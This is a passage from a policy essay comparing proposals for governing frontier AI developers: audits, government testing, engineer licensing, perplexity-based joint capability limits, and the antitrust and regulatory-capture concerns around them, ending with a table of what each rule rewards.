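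OpenAI also proposed yearly audits, but developers would hire the auditors, who would check each developer's internal controls and its compliance with its own framework. Khan argues that the government could assess the leading laboratories itself because there are only about five. A bill that Trahan drafted with Jay Obernolte would require third-party audits and let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

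Even a government tester may depend on companies to help create its tests. OpenAI wanted CAISI to work with developers, using their data, to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also decides what counts as dangerous. Companies could reasonably supply data and technical advice, but would have less influence over the result if CAISI published its methods, had outsiders check them and made the final decision.

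### Licences for engineers

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to train, show that they were competent, and follow technical and ethical standards. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers built during the COVID-19 pandemic, some within four weeks. Researchers who studied the tools found basic errors and concluded that none was ready for use with patients.

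A licence could protect an engineer who refused to approve an unsafe launch. The employer would have trouble finding a more compliant replacement, because any other licensed engineer would face the same penalty for approving it. This might help safety researchers who stay in their jobs because they fear that someone less careful would take over. It would also make engineers' efforts to protect their careers more useful to the public, since the safest choice would be to follow the profession's rules even when the employer objected.

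But licensing could make common practice a stronger defense in court. Judges defer to doctors partly because licensing bodies can discipline them, and might start to treat AI engineers the same way. A company whose engineers followed the profession's customs would then be much harder to sue successfully, even if those customs were lax. Legislators could avoid this by stating that following professional standards is evidence of care but not conclusive. Licensing is also better at preventing known errors than dangers the profession doesn't yet understand. And many of the people qualified to write the rules would work for the companies the rules were meant to restrain.

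### Limits that every company accepts

A joint limit is meant to make companies match their peers, because a careful company can stop without falling behind if every other company has to stop at the same point. The federal law that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would back its outside tests and waiting period by giving the government power to block risky training.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure was perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and raising that chance to one in two lowers the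 perplexity to 2.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures four days later and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. A set of tests covering several dangerous abilities would be harder to game but also harder to agree on.

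Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Outside testing costs a newcomer proportionately more than an established company, and the leaders would probably influence the tests. But a waiting period before using a much stronger model would hold back the leaders most, because newcomers don't have such models. Exempting smaller developers until their models were as capable as the leaders' would answer part of the objection.

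A private agreement could also conflict with antitrust law. Ball warns that even sharing safety information directly may do so, and an agreement to hold back products would be more suspect. A government could remove that obstacle by setting the limit itself, but it would still need a way to catch companies that train models in secret.

### What each rule rewards

| Rule | What it rewards | Value of matching peers |
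|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Causing less harm, up to what the company can pay | Little, except as a defence against punitive damages |
| Liability for recklessness | Not ignoring known dangers | High |
| Safe harbour through a certifier | Satisfying the certifier | High if the certifier accepts common practice |
| Safe harbour through a named standard | Following the standard | None, unless peers follow it too |
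| Audits under the White House accord | Having controls and following them | Probably high until outsiders set demanding standards |
| Industry testing body | Passing its tests | Low if the tests are demanding and failure has consequences |
| Licensing | Following the profession's rules | High if courts defer to them |
| Joint limits | Staying below the agreed measure | Matching is the aim, so the benefit depends on the limit |
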